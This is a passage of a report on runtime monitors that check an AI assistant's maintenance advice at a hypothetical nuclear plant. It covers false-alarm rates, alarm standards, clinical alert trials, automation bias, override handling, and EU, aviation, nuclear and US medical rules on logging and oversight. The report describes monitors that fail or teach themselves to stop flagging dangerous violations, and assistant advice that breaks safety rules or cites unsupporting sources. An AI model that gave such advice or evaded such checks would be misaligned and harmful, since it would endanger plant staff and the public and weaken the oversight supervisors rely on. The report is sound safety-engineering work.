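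If the supervisor has nothing to decide, the monitor should log the matter without raising an alert. Alarm engineers already work this way. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the IChemE (Institution of Chemical Engineers) Safety Centre, describes an alarm as indicating a problem that requires the operator to act.

### Why most alerts may be false

Suppose the assistant makes 2,000 recommendations a month and 0.5 per cent of them break a rule. A fairly good monitor might catch 90 per cent of the violations and wrongly flag 2 per cent of the acceptable recommendations.

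`violations = 2,000 × 0.005 = 10`

`real alerts = 10 × 0.9 = 9`

`false alarms = 1,990 × 0.02 ≈ 40`

The supervisors receive about 49 alerts, of which 9 (18 per cent) are real. Most are false because there are 199 acceptable recommendations for every violation, so even a small error rate on the acceptable ones produces a lot of alerts. If the monitor caught all ten violations, the supervisors would get one more real alert. If it halved its false-alarm rate, they would get 20 fewer false ones, and 31 per cent of the alerts would be real. For nine in ten alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one acceptable recommendation in 2,000.

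Checking 49 alerts a month at ten minutes each takes about eight hours, which is manageable for a plant. The bigger problem is that false alarms damage the monitor's credibility. Human factors research distinguishes over-reliance on automation from disuse, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that false alarms often cause disuse. A supervisor who has checked eight alerts in a row and found nothing may not check the ninth.

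The low share also weakens the case for withholding advice. At 18 per cent, withholding advice does less harm on average than giving it only if following bad advice is more than four times as harmful as missing good advice.

A second check can reduce interruptions. A different labeller could read the same text, or an engineer could look at each alert before it reaches the control room. Suppose this check confirms 90 per cent of the real alerts and rejects 80 per cent of the false ones. The plant can delete the rejected alerts or list them for somebody to read every day.

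| Design | Alerts that interrupt | Real ones among them | Alerts in the daily list | Real ones in the list | Violations with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second check | 49 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Delete what the second check rejects | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| List what the second check rejects | 16 | 8 | 33 | 1 | 1 |

With either form of second check, about half of the alerts that interrupt supervisors are real. Deleting the rejected alerts roughly doubles the number of missed violations, while keeping them in a list lets supervisors still find those violations. But only about one entry in 33 on that list is real, so people will soon stop reading it unless someone is assigned to do so.

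These numbers hold only if the second check's errors are independent of the first's. If both labellers misread "the standby pump", the second will confirm the first one's false alarm. The tier should also depend on how serious and urgent the problem is, as well as how probable. A doubtful alert that the plant will lose both trains within the hour should interrupt someone, while a near-certain violation in next month's schedule can go in the list.

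### Limits on alarm rates

Process plants have struggled with excessive alarms for decades, and three documents set out how to manage them. IEC 62682 is the international standard, ISA-18.2 comes from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191 is a guide from an association of companies that use industrial equipment. The British safety regulator, HSE, lists the British edition of IEC 62682 as relevant good practice in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*. The IChemE Safety Centre compiled the main limits.

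| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per 10 minutes in steady operation | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Stale alarms, active for about a day or more | Under 5 (IEC and ISA) or under 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Mix of priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | No figure |

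An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five. The target of one alarm per ten minutes allows an operator that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. (The guidance dates from 2021. Since then a second edition of IEC 62682 and a fourth edition of EEMUA 191 have appeared, so a plant should check the current text.)

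A rate of 49 alerts a month is far below these limits, since one alarm every ten minutes comes to about 4,300 in a 30-day month. A monitor could therefore meet every alarm-rate target even if four in five of its alerts were false. *From Managing to Optimizing Alarms*, an article in ISA's magazine, makes the related point that effective alarms depend on the right choices rather than a specific number.

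The limits are more useful when applied to all the alarms on a console, because the operator has to handle the monitor's alerts as well as the equipment alarms. The automation supplier Emerson lists a typical target of under 12 alarms an hour on average and calls for action above 18. Some consoles already have too many alarms to add the monitor's alerts. Walker and colleagues report 500 alarms in a day at the Teesside wind farm, or about 21 an hour.

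Averages can also hide the worst periods. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering describes a case where operators received an average of 16.5 alarms an hour, just below that action limit, but a timeline showed long stretches with an unacceptable load. The third edition of EEMUA 191 treated steady operation and upsets separately. For upsets, engineers average the alarm counts from each day's busiest ten minutes over the month, according to *EEMUA 191 Implications of Revision 3 on KPIs*. When Honeywell (2005) surveyed 37 consoles, about a third met the guideline for normal operation, but the limit of ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset was harder to meet.

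A monitor can overload supervisors by raising many alerts for one error. Suppose train A returns to service on Friday and nobody logs it. That afternoon an engineer asks the assistant to plan the next month's work on train B, and it proposes 12 jobs within a few minutes. The monitor raises 12 false alarms because the log still shows A out of service. It should group them into a single alert that lists the affected proposals and warns that A's status may be out of date.

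### Traffic-light alerts at Penda Health

The largest body of evidence on how busy professionals respond to alerts from a language model comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and a year's internship, provide most of the care there. Penda's system, AI Consult, checks their notes for mistakes during a visit. Unlike the monitor at the plant, AI Consult checks people rather than an AI, so its results are evidence about how people respond to alerts, not about how well a program can supervise an assistant.

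*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses three signals. A green tick means the system found no problems. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though the clinician may still leave the decision unchanged.

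Penda took many attempts to get the thresholds and timing right. Early versions raised too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that threshold. It also tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it. A supervisor who has already briefed a crew may also find it awkward to change the plan. Penda moved the check to when the clinician finishes a field in the record, and cut the average response time to under three seconds.

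The study covered 39,849 visits. Half of the clinicians saw the alerts. For the other half, the system logged its alerts without showing them. Independent doctors who rated a sample of the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who saw the alerts. However, these doctors agreed only moderately about what counted as an error. AI Consult used a model from OpenAI, which paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

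These results took more than showing clinicians the alerts. At first, 35 to 40 per cent of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as among clinicians who were not shown the alerts. Penda then fixed delays in the software, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the system, coached people individually and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The figure fell to 20 per cent among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40 per cent among those who did not.

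Ranking supervisors by how often they resolve alerts is reasonable if nearly all the alerts are correct. At the hypothetical plant, where 18 per cent are correct, it would reward supervisors for acting on false alarms.

#### How often clinicians overrode the alerts

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in the same network, in which experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and how clinicians responded to them. The experts rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4 per cent. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The experts judged 71.6 per cent of the clinicians' decisions about the alerts to be unjustified.

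So people ignored about a quarter of the advice and followed most of the rest only in part, even though it was nearly always sound. A plant whose alerts are mostly false should expect worse. The trial added no incentives to use the system, so it is probably a better guide than the earlier study to what happens when a plant installs a monitor and does nothing more to encourage its use.

The trial also did not show that the system improved patients' outcomes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the system and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the result favoured the system but was also consistent with no benefit. Failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, which made a modest effect hard to detect. Accidents at a plant are also rare, so the plant will have to judge its alerts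 mainly by how people respond to them.

### When professionals receive wrong advice

Automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output, leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as replacing a bearing when the actual fault is loose bolts. An error of omission is overlooking a problem because the machine did not flag it. A monitor is meant to prevent errors of commission, but it can cause both kinds. A supervisor may act on a false alarm or stop looking for problems because the monitor is there to find them.

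In a 2010 review summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey traced both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. If they are right, telling busy operators to be more careful will achieve little unless the plant also gives them less to attend to.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured how wrong advice affected 46 dermatology doctors. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources. The doctors judged whether the sources supported that answer and could then change their own. With the advice, their average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

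In 48 cases, the doctor's initial answer was right and the model's was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random, so some doctors may have been persuaded by the answer first and then judged its sources generously. Even so, the result is worrying for nuclear assistants that cite their documents, because citations are supposed to help people catch mistakes.

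Dermatologists in that study gave up a right answer in 35 per cent of the cases where the model was wrong, or about 2 per cent of all cases. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimating the share of tumour cells in a sample abandoned a right judgement for wrong advice in 38 of all 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. They corrected a wrong judgement 29 times, so changing their minds did more harm than good. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it appeared to make them larger.

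Explanations do not reliably prevent over-reliance on AI. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians became less accurate when they received systematically biased AI recommendations, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance in some settings but reduced it when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem alone.

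An alert should therefore be quick to check. The witness should link to the log entry for train A, so that the supervisor can read the plant's own record instead of a model's description of it. This matters for false alarms too, because a rule number and two log entries could make a wrong alert as convincing as a citation made wrong medical advice, although Chanda and colleagues did not test alerts. Before the supervisor sees an answer from the assistant, the monitor should mark any citations that do not support the claim.

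Another approach is to ask people for their own decision before showing them the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this has reduced over-reliance in experiments. For example, an engineer could write down the likely cause of a vibration before opening the assistant's diagnosis. This takes extra time, so a plant would reserve it for diagnoses with serious consequences. It also does not fully prevent over-reliance, since the dermatologists had all committed to an answer first and many still abandoned a correct one.

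### From a supervisor's answer to a tested change

A supervisor who closes an alert has information that the monitor lacks, such as whether A was really out of service. The form for closing the alert should have separate fields for whether the alert was right and what the supervisor did. In an emergency, a senior operator may accept a recommendation that breaks a rule, which means the alert was right even though the operator overrode it. A form with only a "dismiss" button would record that override and a false alarm in the same way.

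Optional feedback would produce too little data. Penda's clinicians rated only 12.5 per cent of AI Consult's responses, and 94.5 per cent of those ratings were positive. With 16 interruptions a month, a plant can require supervisors to give feedback on each one. It should also accept "cannot tell" as an answer, and an engineer should check a sample of the answers against the equipment records, because supervisors make mistakes too.

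Once the plant confirms an error, an engineer has to find its source, since the same false alarm can have several causes.

| What the engineer finds | What has to change |
|---|---|
| Nobody logged A's return to service | The way staff record returns |
| The labeller took "the standby pump" to mean the wrong train | The labeller |
| The formula lacks an exception that the licence allows | The formula, with the licensing staff's approval |
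| The assistant used an old manual | The assistant's documents |
| A crew started work while the proposal was on hold | Training, or the procedure for releasing work |

Each change can cause new errors. For example, after Walker and colleagues' monitor adds a confirmed unsafe response to its dictionary, it may flag safe advice that uses similar words.

The IChemE Safety Centre suggests testing alarm changes by going through the past month or year of alarms and working out what would have happened with the change in place. A plant can likewise run a changed monitor over last year's trace, as well as the expert's test cases. It can then run the new version in shadow mode beside the old one. A month of shadow running would include only about ten violations at the invented plant, so it is better at revealing extra false alarms than new misses. The plant should put the change into use only after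 someone with authority over that part has approved the results.

### What a monitor should learn from overrides

A monitor that adjusts itself to raise fewer alerts of the kinds supervisors dismiss may stop reporting dangerous violations. Suppose crews often begin work on train B when train A's pump is running again but has not yet passed its test. Supervisors dismiss the alerts because A is "basically back", and after 30 dismissals the monitor stops raising them. The next time, A fails its test while B is disassembled, and supervisors have received no alert.

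The dismissals were evidence of what people at the plant habitually do, not of what the rule allows. The two can differ greatly. In the Kenyan trial, if AI Consult had treated the clinicians' responses to red alerts as correct answers, it would have learned mostly from decisions that the experts considered unjustified.

Ignoring overrides would also be a mistake, because supervisors who keep dismissing the same alert may well be right. Penda relaxed its threshold for gaps in a patient's history even though the alerts were not unreasonable, because acting on all of them would have required too much change in how the clinics worked. Penda could do that because the threshold was its own. A plant may decide to move an alert from a pop-up to the daily list, but it cannot relax a licence condition just because staff find it inconvenient.

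Overrides should therefore prompt a review and never change a rule by themselves. If supervisors dismiss more than, say, five alerts under one rule in a month, the rule's owner should find out why. In the example, the owner could discover that the test takes too long to schedule, and fix that. Meanwhile, supervisors need some relief from alerts they know are false. Alarm systems provide this through shelving, which hides an alarm for a limited time and brings it back automatically. A supervisor could shelve the alerts about train A until somebody corrects the log or the shift ends. The next supervisor should be able to see which alerts are shelved.

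### When there is no alert

Staff may also come to read a screen without alerts as approval. Penda's first version showed nothing when it had no concerns, and clinicians waited in case an alert was on its way. Adding a green tick ended the waiting, but staff can easily misread a tick as meaning that there are no errors. Doctors who reviewed the records found diagnostic errors in 20.5 per cent of visits that ended in green for diagnosis, and treatment errors in 33.6 per cent of those that ended in green for treatment. Error rates for both were higher in visits that ended in yellow or red. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30 per cent whatever the colour.

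At the invented plant, the absence of an alert would be strong evidence that a recommendation follows the rules the monitor checks, because only about one of the 1,951 recommendations left unflagged each month breaks one of those rules. It would be no evidence that a diagnosis is right, because the monitor cannot check a diagnosis with a formal rule. The display should state what the monitor covered, for example "No violation found under 14 rules. Diagnosis not checked."

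Staff who reviewed 100 unflagged recommendations a month at random would find a missed violation only about every 20 months. They would learn more by comparing unflagged diagnoses with what technicians found inside the pumps, since wrong diagnoses are probably more common than missed violations. They can also insert a few known violations into a training copy of the system and see whether supervisors notice the ones that trigger no alert.

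## Legal and regulatory duties to monitor and keep records

The invented plant's 72-hour rule limits how long a train may be out of service, whether a person or an AI assistant plans the repair. It does not require the plant to monitor the assistant or keep records of its advice. Doing so is neither necessary to meet the deadline nor enough to guarantee it. Any duty to monitor or keep records has to come from another rule.

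That rule may be a law on AI or one of an industry's general rules on records and incidents, which apply whatever tools people use. As of October 2026, most AI-specific duties are in drafts or in laws that do not apply yet, so the general rules matter more.

### The EU AI Act

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply to high-risk systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A European nuclear plant supplies electricity, so its assistant is high-risk if it meets this definition.

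A search tool for old condition reports probably does not qualify. A tool that diagnoses cooling-pump alarms in real time is more likely to, because people act on its diagnoses. Its vendor could argue that the engineer makes the decision, and that the Act's examples, systems that monitor water pressure or control fire alarms, are more like alarms than advisory tools.

The Act also exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a person's assessment. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) makes this judgement itself and must document it. Sorting condition reports seems procedural, but a provider that relied on the exemption would have to explain why misfiling a report of a leak among reports of broken chairs poses no significant risk.

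If the assistant is high-risk, Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires it to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people identify risks, follow the system's performance after its sale and monitor it in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, so providers of other systems must decide whether to log the text of each recommendation.

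Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. A runtime monitor could help a provider comply, but the article does not require one.

Article 26 binds the deployer, here the plant. The plant must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the plant has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. The duty to monitor is only as specific as the provider's instructions, so a buyer should read them before signing the contract.

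Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The plant holds much of this data, such as records of overrides and confirmed false alarms, so the contract should specify what the plant will share.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authority within 15 days in most cases, 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An incident counts if the system caused the harm "directly or indirectly". This matters for assistants because their advice does harm only when somebody follows it. The European Commission has drafted guidance on what these words cover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. If a monitor stops a dangerous proposal before it causes harm, the provider has no incident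 to report, so an authority that reads only incident reports would not learn how often the assistant makes such proposals.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. A system on the market before its date comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly. Providers often replace the language model inside an assistant, which would bring an older system under the duties if authorities treat the replacement as a significant design change.

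### Aviation has its own route

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to a cockpit assistant. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that new aviation rules on AI safety components must take the Act's technical requirements into account. Those requirements include Article 12 on logs and Article 14 on oversight, but not Articles 26, 72 and 73, so aviation relies on its own law for user duties and incident reporting. Under Regulation 376/2014, pilots, engineers and controllers must report certain safety occurrences within 72 hours, whether or not AI was involved.

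EASA classifies AI systems by how much they leave people to do. The descriptions in the table follow a paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September. The examples are invented.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, information automation | Collects and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | A program that cleans up sensor data overnight |
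| 1, assistance | Supports a person's understanding or decision | An assistant that compares diversion airports for the crew |
| 2, cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | A system that changes radio frequency while the pilot watches |
| 3, advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | A cargo drone that chooses its own route |

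In Level 1A the AI improves the information a person receives, and in Level 1B it helps the person decide. Most of the assistants discussed so far would be 1B. The level is based on the AI's authority rather than the harm it can do, so EASA also adjusts its requirements to the safety impact.

According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warns against rules that give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. The dispute is mainly about Level 2 and 3 AI systems. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035.

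#### The proposal of November 2025

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes them as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the Act's technical requirements. They cover Levels 1 and 2. EASA told Halldale that organisations would have to "define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations, and maintain traceable records". The records are meant to support oversight, investigations and safety improvements.

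A certified system could not learn while in operation. Developers would train it offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change, so an investigator could establish which version gave the advice. EASA also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and asks for a workable role for that person that includes training, alerts, override and recovery.

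It is less clear whether the proposal covers assistants built on large language models. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal's subject as data-driven AI. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, give language models as an example of hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with reasoning from stored knowledge. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, the proposal excludes hybrid AI with a high safety impact. If EASA keeps both the classification and the exclusion, the first set of specifications could fail to cover the cockpit assistants that most need monitoring.

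120magl also lists AI verification tools without independent human checks among the exclusions. A monitor that uses a language model as its judge might be such a tool.

None of this binds airlines yet. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet published its responses, AVweb reported. A second proposal, originally planned for 2026, will connect the general specifications to the binding rules for each part of aviation. According to EASA's terms of reference, the affected regulations include those on aircrew, air traffic control, aerodromes and information security. Until then, EASA can set special conditions for a single certification project, as it did in *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* after applicants proposed to embed neural networks in their systems.

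#### The concept paper of June 2026

EASA also publishes concept papers that show applicants what the agency may later expect of them. Issue 02, from 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, but EASA says the paper "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". Proposed Issue 03, from June 2026, adds Level 3, symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. EASA (2026) accepted comments on the proposal until 12 August.

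mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) summarises its opening chapters. They include language models in the scope and allow developers to use ready-made ones, but only with strict limits on how critical the use may be. For Level 3, the draft describes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the watching that a person would otherwise do. This comes close to a runtime monitor, except that a monitor for an assistant reports to a supervisor and does not replace one.

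The draft would also allow assurance requirements one level lower for a system shown to make operations safer, except where failure would be catastrophic. An applicant would need records from service or shadow operation to show this benefit. Airlines would then have a financial reason to keep good logs, which may improve the logs more than a legal duty to keep them would.

#### Tools whose output somebody checks

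Maintenance planners and engineers often use AI as a tool on the ground rather than as part of an aircraft. EASA proposes that such tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification", which is a formal demonstration that a tool is fit for its purpose. If people rely on a tool's output in safety-related work without this verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

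This is a sensible way to save effort, but much depends on what counts as verifying "independently". An engineer who reads an assistant's diagnosis and then the page it cites has checked the citation but has not independently diagnosed the fault. Approval from a monitor that checks formal rules would not count as full verification either.

### Nuclear regulators

The NRC has no rule specifically for AI assistants at power plants. Much of its published AI activity concerns its own staff, who use Microsoft 365 Copilot and an in-house tool called SimplifAI. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reported in September 2026 that a new strategy was due within months and that the agency wants inspectors to spend less time on administration, but these plans do not address plants' own duties.

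Caroline Carusone, the NRC's chief AI officer, said the agency needs to understand what the AI used in plants does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail. The agency is also evaluating where its approach may have to change. It is useful for a plant to prepare for these questions, but they are not requirements it could breach.

Plants must still follow the rules that apply to all their work. Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 requires them to keep records as evidence of activities affecting quality, which include work on safety equipment. Under 10 CFR 50.73, a plant that operates in a condition its technical specifications prohibit must send the NRC a written report within 60 days explaining the causes, including human errors. An assistant's bad advice could appear in that report as part of the cause, but if a supervisor rejected the advice, the plant would have no event to report.

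These details may change soon. In May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale within 18 months, by late November 2026. A plant should check the deadlines in the regulations before programming them into a monitor.

In September 2024 the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It advises developers to consider how much autonomy an AI system has and what would happen if it failed, and to plan for its performance to decline during use. The paper offers principles but creates no duties. The plant's licence and existing regulations remain binding in all three countries.

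### Medical advice software in the United States

A hospital's duties depend first on whether its software is a medical device. Under a US law of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
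- It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies these conditions in its guidance on clinical decision support, which it revised in January 2026. The guidance, unlike the statute, is not binding. The FDA considers software for time-critical decisions unlikely to meet the condition on independent review, because the professional has too little time to review the advice. An assistant that advises during a cardiac arrest would therefore probably be a device, while one that suggests a follow-up appointment and cites the guideline it relies on might not be.

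If the software is a device, its manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, usually within 30 days. Hospitals must report deaths that a device may have caused. If the software is not a device, none of these duties applies, and any monitoring is up to the hospital and its other regulators. The guidance therefore determines who escapes the monitoring duties and does not itself set any. (The FDA also has a language-model assistant for its own staff, called Elsa, which has no bearing on what hospitals must do.)

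A person's review can reduce the duties on the software under the US condition on independent review, EASA's filter for tools, and the AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks. This is reasonable if the review works, but the dermatologists sometimes replaced their own right answers with the model's wrong ones. An operator that relies on human review to avoid a duty should therefore measure how many errors the reviewers catch.

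### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who is bound | What they must observe | What they must record | What they must report | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, critical infrastructure | Provider and deployer | Risks and performance in use | Automatic logs, kept at least six months | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days | Law, applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Nobody yet; later, aviation organisations that develop or use AI | Deviations from their own performance indicators | Traceable records | Left here to existing aviation law | Draft |
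| EASA's concept paper, Issue 03 | Nobody | Continuing risks, as advice | Evidence for a later approval, as advice | Nothing | Draft guidance |
| EU aviation occurrence reporting | Aviation staff and their organisations | Safety occurrences of any cause | Occurrence reports | Listed occurrences, within 72 hours | Law in force |
| NRC regulations | Licence holder | The plant's compliance, not the assistant's | Evidence of work affecting quality | Emergency departures within an hour, prohibited conditions within 60 days | Law in force, under revision |
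| Joint nuclear paper | Nobody | Declining performance, as advice | Documentation, as advice | Nothing | Published principles |
| US advice software that is a device | Manufacturer, and hospitals for some incidents | Complaints and malfunctions | Complaint and incident files | Deaths and serious injuries, usually within 30 days | Law in force |
| US advice software that is not a device | Nobody under device law | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Exempt by statute |

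None of these regimes sets a maximum miss rate for a monitor. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the provider to declare the figures. EASA would have organisations define their own indicators. The nearest thing to a number is in the draft aviation specifications, which grade hazards by likelihood. An "extremely improbable" hazard is one expected less than once in a billion hours of operation, according to 120magl. That figure limits how often a hazard may occur, and it becomes a permitted miss rate only if an engineer can fill in the rest of this product:

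`harm per hour = dangerous proposals per hour × miss rate × share followed × share that cause harm`

The hypothetical plant could use its logs to estimate the number of dangerous proposals and the miss rate. It has far less evidence about how often staff follow a missed proposal and how often harm results.

No regime in the table requires a check of each recommendation, either. The EU AI Act does require such a check for another use. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for police and border work. A plant that counts as critical infrastructure might satisfy the Act by reviewing its logs every month, even if acting on one of the logged recommendations had already left it without a working train.

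A good argument for the lighter rule is that two people should not have to verify the priority of every minor repair. But the rule leaves the operator to decide which recommendations need checking before anyone acts on them. No regulation therefore requires a plant to install a runtime monitor for the two-train rules, and a plant that installs one does so to prevent an accident.

### A log entry for an investigator

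An investigator needs to know what the assistant recommended, what the monitor found, what the supervisor saw and what people then did. The proposal made on Monday at 22:00 was to isolate train B on Tuesday at 08:00, while train A was out until noon. Its complete log entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and time | Recommendation 4417, Monday 22:00:07, plant clock |
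| Request | The planner's question, word for word, with a staff code |
| Sources | Seal manual, edition 6; B's work order; maintenance log as updated at 21:52 |
| Assistant | Versions of the model, its instructions and its settings |
| Output | The full text as generated, and the text that appeared on the screen |
| Labels | Proposal to isolate B from 08:00 to 14:00 (form); A unavailable until 12:00 (work order) |
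| Check | Site rule 12, version 3; monitor version 2.4; would be violated at 08:00 |
| Alert | Sent to the shift supervisor at 22:00:09, opened at 22:10 |
| Decision | Moved to 14:00 if A is back; supervisor's code, time and reason |
| Outcome | A passed its test at 12:40; work on B began at 14:20 |

The entry has to contain the output, because a language model may answer differently when an investigator repeats the question. It needs both the generated text and the displayed text, because the monitor may have withheld or marked part of the answer. The version numbers let an engineer run the same labels through the same formula and check whether the monitor produces the same result.

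The log must also include recommendations that raised no alert. TRAC saves a record only when an event changes a formula. If its labeller overlooks a proposal to isolate B, the formula may stay the same, and an investigator looking into the missed violation would find no trace of the proposal in the witness. Logging every recommendation as text takes little storage, since 2,000 entries a month at 50 kilobytes each take up about 100 megabytes.

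The supervisor and the investigator need different explanations. EASA's Issue 02 has separate chapters on explainability after operations and on what users need at the time. According to mefby, under the 2026 draft accident investigators likewise get the detailed technical account, while a pilot in flight should get only what is useful at that moment. The log should contain the full entry above, and the alert should show only a few lines of it.

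#### Detecting changes to the log

After an accident, somebody may have a reason to alter the record. Among the checks that Buscemi and colleagues derive from Article 14 is that a system's actions and decisions go into tamper-evident logs. One way to build such a log is to give each entry a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, and to include the previous entry's hash in the calculation:

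`hash_n = H( entry_n, hash_(n−1) )`

If someone changes Monday's entry, its hash changes, and so does every later one. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the plant should send the latest one to an outside party every day. The chain reveals later changes but cannot show that an entry was true when the monitor wrote it. If nobody logged A's return, for example, the hashes would not reveal the omission.

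#### How long to keep it

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for many maintenance errors. If an assistant blames a bearing for a problem caused by loose bolts, the bolts may not cause a failure until the following year. European aircraft maintenance organisations must keep detailed maintenance records for three years. In the United States, 10 CFR 50.71 requires nuclear plants to keep any record required by regulation until the licence ends, unless the regulation sets a period. A conversation with an assistant does not automatically count as such a record, but it may if it is part of the evidence for a safety-related repair.

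A plant could keep the recommendation, the verdict and the decision for as long as it keeps the record of the work itself. It could delete the rest of the conversation sooner, unless an investigation is open.

### Privacy and security limits

A log that identifies supervisors and records their response times contains personal data. In the EU, the GDPR allows an employer to keep such data only for a stated purpose and no longer than that purpose requires. Article 26 of the AI Act will also require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work.

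Response times can show that a supervisor approved a document without reading it, so the supervisor could be fired because of them. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that pilots' operational data needs protection from punitive and commercial use, and that anyone who uses it should have the pilots' collective consent. Its argument is partly about ownership and pay, but protection also matters for safety, because a supervisor who expects the log to be used against them can leave the document open for ten minutes without reading it, and the response time will mislead the investigator. A plant should therefore agree with its staff in advance that the log is for safety investigations, and say what the exceptions are.

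The plant can store staff codes in the log and keep the list matching codes to names elsewhere, with access only for an investigation. Personal details in free text are harder to separate, particularly in a hospital, where the question may describe a patient. Deleting them later would also break the chain of hashes. One solution is to encrypt these passages and calculate the hash from the encrypted version. Destroying the key when the retention period ends then makes the passages unreadable but leaves the chain intact.

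An attacker could also use the log, because it shows when each train will be out of service and which alerts supervisors tend to dismiss. If the vendor runs the assistant on its own computers, this information leaves the site. US law restricts who may see certain security information about nuclear plants, so the plant has to keep that information out of both the assistant's requests and the log. The monitor needs permission to add entries but not to change or delete them, and the assistant needs no access to the log.

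A vendor still needs some of the data to improve its product and, in the EU, to meet Article 72. The plant can send the software versions, the type of error and a reworded example, and leave out names, equipment numbers and outage dates.

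## How much the monitor itself can be trusted

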